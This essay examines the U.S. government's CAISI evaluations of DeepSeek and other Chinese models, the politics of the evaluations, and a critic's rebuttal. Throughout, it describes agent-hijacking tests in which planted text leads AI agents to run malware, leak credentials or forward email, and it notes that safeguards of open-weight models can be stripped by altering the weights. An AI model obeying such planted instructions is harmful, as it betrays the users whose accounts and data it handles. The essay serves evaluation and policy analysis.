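The Biden administration created the U.S. AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A month later, the Trump administration published a national strategy called America's AI Action Plan. Its stated goal is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as quoted in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026).

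The plan directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. NIST presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a response to that directive. CAISI also had to compare the abilities of American and "adversary" AI, track the adoption of foreign systems, and look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems.

The office has since changed its name again. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". By late November, the office's web page used the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still under NIST. The duties listed there include making voluntary agreements with AI developers, resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and helping to ensure US dominance of international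 standards.

An office with these duties has an interest in the result of the comparison, because it works with American AI companies and its mandate treats Chinese ones as adversaries. The order to publish, as NIST describes it, covers only Chinese models, so the public is likely to hear more about their weaknesses than about those of American models.

But CAISI began its hijacking research before the Action Plan. In January 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it ran experiments and published an 81% success rate for hijacking attacks against an American model. Its staff later helped write the paper on the Gray Swan competition, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to hijack. An office that wanted only to flatter American AI would probably not have published either result.

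### Lutnick's statement and CAISI's scores

NIST's announcement opened with a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called the evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". He said it showed that American AI "dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI's scores are more mixed. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI listed results for several of the models in the DeepSeek evaluation:

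| Benchmark | Best American model | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | GPT-5: 73.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | Opus 4: 66.7 | 54.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPT-5: 91.9 | 77.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Opus 4: 90.2 | 89.0 |

"Far behind" fairly describes the cybersecurity result, but DeepSeek was only about one point behind on general knowledge. On the mathematics test, V3.1 beat Opus 4, which scored 66.7.

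Lutnick's warning about foreign AI goes further beyond the evidence. The only foreign models CAISI had tested came from one Chinese company. It had also found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was much closer to DeepSeek's R1-0528 on hijacking than to the closed American models. A company that followed Lutnick's advice and replaced R1-0528 with gpt-oss would have gained little protection against phishing attempts.

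Some of the report's defenders also generalized from DeepSeek to all Chinese models. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington consulting firm, took the report as confirmation that Chinese models in general are "easier to subvert". Three models from one developer can't establish that, and CAISI's own later results for GLM-5.2 count against it. In the same article, Kaushik compared the situation to "Huawei on steroids", which suggests a different danger from hijacking. The usual worry about Huawei's network equipment is that the Chinese government could use it to spy, whereas anyone who can get a model to read their text could exploit one that is easy to hijack, including ordinary criminals.

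### The tone of CAISI's later evaluations

CAISI's next reports on Chinese models were drier in tone, and none opened with a statement from a cabinet secretary. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released and took it as a sign of growing depth in China's AI industry. It also noted that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

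In 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. But in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI found that the model was cheaper than its closest American competitor, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, and said that it had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results.

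CAISI described the safeguards and security of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, as "mixed" in its assessment that July. It published the developer's claims alongside its own measurements and reported that known hijacking attacks had never worked on the model. These reports show that the office could publish findings favourable to Chinese companies under the same president and mandate, but they don't prove that the 2025 test was fair.

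In June 2026, it became unclear whether CAISI would keep publishing its test results. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about press reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop. He cited the DeepSeek evaluation as the kind of work that helps developers "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms", and asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 assessment twelve days after the letter, so publication had not stopped altogether. Secret testing would be worse for anyone who suspects political bias, because outsiders could not even compare the figures with the official statements.

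### Congress, the federal ban and Beijing

Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told the press he hoped the report would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which would stop federal executive agencies from using DeepSeek. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, had introduced the bill in February 2025, almost eight months before CAISI published anything about DeepSeek and hijacking. It was still with the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*.

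The executive branch then acted on its own. On October 19, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security made public an order that civilian agencies remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. According to KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters story, the department said that sensitive data could reach the Chinese government and that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the department had issued the order in late July under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, and that it also cited flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

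Hijacking could come under "other security vulnerabilities", but neither account of the order mentions CAISI's test. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, did not mention it either when he welcomed the ban. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he relied on the committee's own investigation, in which it accused DeepSeek of spying, theft and evading export controls. His bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, which Congress had not passed at the time, would extend the ban to all AI models from foreign adversaries.

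The order also covers services that other companies build with DeepSeek's models. If an American supplier runs the downloaded weights on its own servers, the department's worry about servers in China mostly doesn't apply. The hijacking result would be a better argument against such a service, because the model has the same weakness wherever it runs. But the same argument would apply to a service built on gpt-oss.

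China's Foreign Ministry responded to the 2026 ban the next day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology and trade, but did not address CAISI's measurements. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the ban.

### Hartford's case

The sharpest criticism of the 2025 report came from Hartford, who called it a "political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He has a stake in open models because he makes models such as Dolphin, which he describes as uncensored, and he discloses this. He argues that the government wanted to protect American AI companies from a free competitor, and cites the Action Plan and Lutnick's statement as evidence of industrial policy.

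Hartford is right that the evaluation served an industrial policy, and NIST made little effort to hide that. But a government can commission a test for political reasons and still get an accurate measurement, so the details of the test matter more than the motive. Hartford omits a major part of the test, agent hijacking. He lists only four findings: that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak, sometimes echo the Chinese government, do slightly worse on some benchmarks and allegedly cost more per token.

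### No backdoor, and no data sent to China

Hartford's main complaint is that the report contains no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. NIST's announcement neither reported such evidence nor alleged any of these things, and Hartford attributes the talk of compromised weights to an online panic after the report came out. But a hijacking attack doesn't need a backdoor. In the simulation, CAISI's agents ran malware that planted text had told them to download.

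He also accuses NIST of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's own service, which sends users' prompts to China, and the downloaded weights, which don't. This is a good objection to worries about Chinese access to data, and it weakens NIST's use of download figures as a sign of risk. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. But downloads are at least a rough guide to exposure to hijacking, since any of those copies could be used to run an agent.

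Hartford invites readers to run the weights locally with a network monitor open and see that the model sends nothing. That test would work for a model that only answers questions. But if the owner connects the model to a mailbox and a stranger's email hijacks the model, the monitor will show only an ordinary outgoing email, possibly to someone with no connection to China.

Being able to run a model locally does weaken the case against DeepSeek on jailbreaking. CAISI acknowledged in its GLM-5.2 report that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, for example by altering the weights so that it no longer refuses. A determined criminal doesn't need a jailbreak, so the 94% figure for R1-0528 is a weaker guide to the harm they could do. With hijacking, the person hosting the model is the victim and has good reason to keep its defences in place.

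Hartford does advise developers not to rely on a model's own safeguards, and to screen prompts and answers with a second model such as LlamaGuard. This is sensible, but a filter that looks for harmful content could easily miss a hijacking, because a request to forward an email looks harmless whether the user or an attacker wrote it.

### The missing comparisons

Hartford says CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models, and that doing so would have shown that open models generally have fewer layers of safety. The first claim is wrong as stated, because CAISI tested gpt-oss, which Hartford himself says elsewhere in the essay is easy to jailbreak. But he has a point when he says CAISI should have included Llama, Mistral and Falcon, because a single American open-weight model can't show how open models do in general.

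The gpt-oss result supports his argument more than he seems to have noticed. NIST's "12 times" sentence was accurate because it specified "frontier" models. But the strongest criticism of how the government presented the hijacking result is that a reader who saw only the announcement could not have known that an American model had done nearly as badly as R1-0528.

Hartford also wanted a comparison with older American models, such as GPT-3 in 2020. That wouldn't help a business choosing a model in September 2025, when GPT-5 was available, but it could help explain the gap, since DeepSeek might have been at an earlier stage of the same development. In CAISI's January experiments, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model seven months older than R1-0528. In the later test, the rates for R1-0528 were 37% to 49%. The tasks and scoring differed,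 so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that DeepSeek's models did badly just because they were at an earlier stage.

His complaint that CAISI checked models for Chinese bias but not American bias concerns a separate part of the evaluation. The hijacking tests measured whether an agent would take harmful actions, such as sending a stranger the user's password, and that doesn't depend on anyone's political views.

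### Private benchmarks

Hartford objects that CAISI used "secret benchmarks" that nobody else can reproduce. NIST confirmed in its announcement that some of the 19 benchmarks were private and that CAISI had built them with universities and other federal agencies, but it did not identify them.

The objection is weaker for the hijacking test than it would be for a secret one. CAISI derived the test from AgentDojo, which is public, as are CAISI's modified version and R1-0528's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run very similar attacks on the same model and see whether it obeys nearly half of them. Matching CAISI's exact percentages would also require the same planted messages and scenarios, which the public code from January may not include.

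The tests of the American models are harder to repeat, because OpenAI and Anthropic could stop offering GPT-5 and Opus 4, or change the filters around them without changing the models' names. DeepSeek's openness therefore makes it easier to hold to account, or to defend, than either American company.

Hartford's objection applies more fully to HijackEval, the private test that CAISI used in 2026. But keeping a test secret stops developers from training their models on it, and DeepSeek V4's results show why this matters. V4 looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's set, which included private tests. Secrecy also means that readers have to trust CAISI, though GLM-5.2's good result on HijackEval is some reassurance that CAISI didn't design the test to make Chinese models fail.

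### Filters around the American models

A more technical objection is that the filters around the hosted American models may account for part of the gap. CAISI left such filters on when it tested GLM-5.2 against American models, but NIST's 2025 announcement does not mention whether they were on for the DeepSeek evaluation.

The 2025 results are slight evidence that the low hijacking rates for GPT-5 and Opus 4 came from resistance in the models themselves rather than from filters. A filter that looks for malicious code should lower the malware rate more than the rate for sending out login credentials, but both rates were 4% for GPT-5 and Opus 4. However, a filter that detects planted instructions of any kind would also have lowered both. GPT-5's lead over V3.1 in the Gray Swan competition is stronger evidence, because companies were asked to switch their filters off.

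For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with such filters disabled. Running the hijacking test on those versions as well would show how much of the gap comes from the filters. Adding a freely available filter to DeepSeek's model would show how much of the gap a careful user could close.
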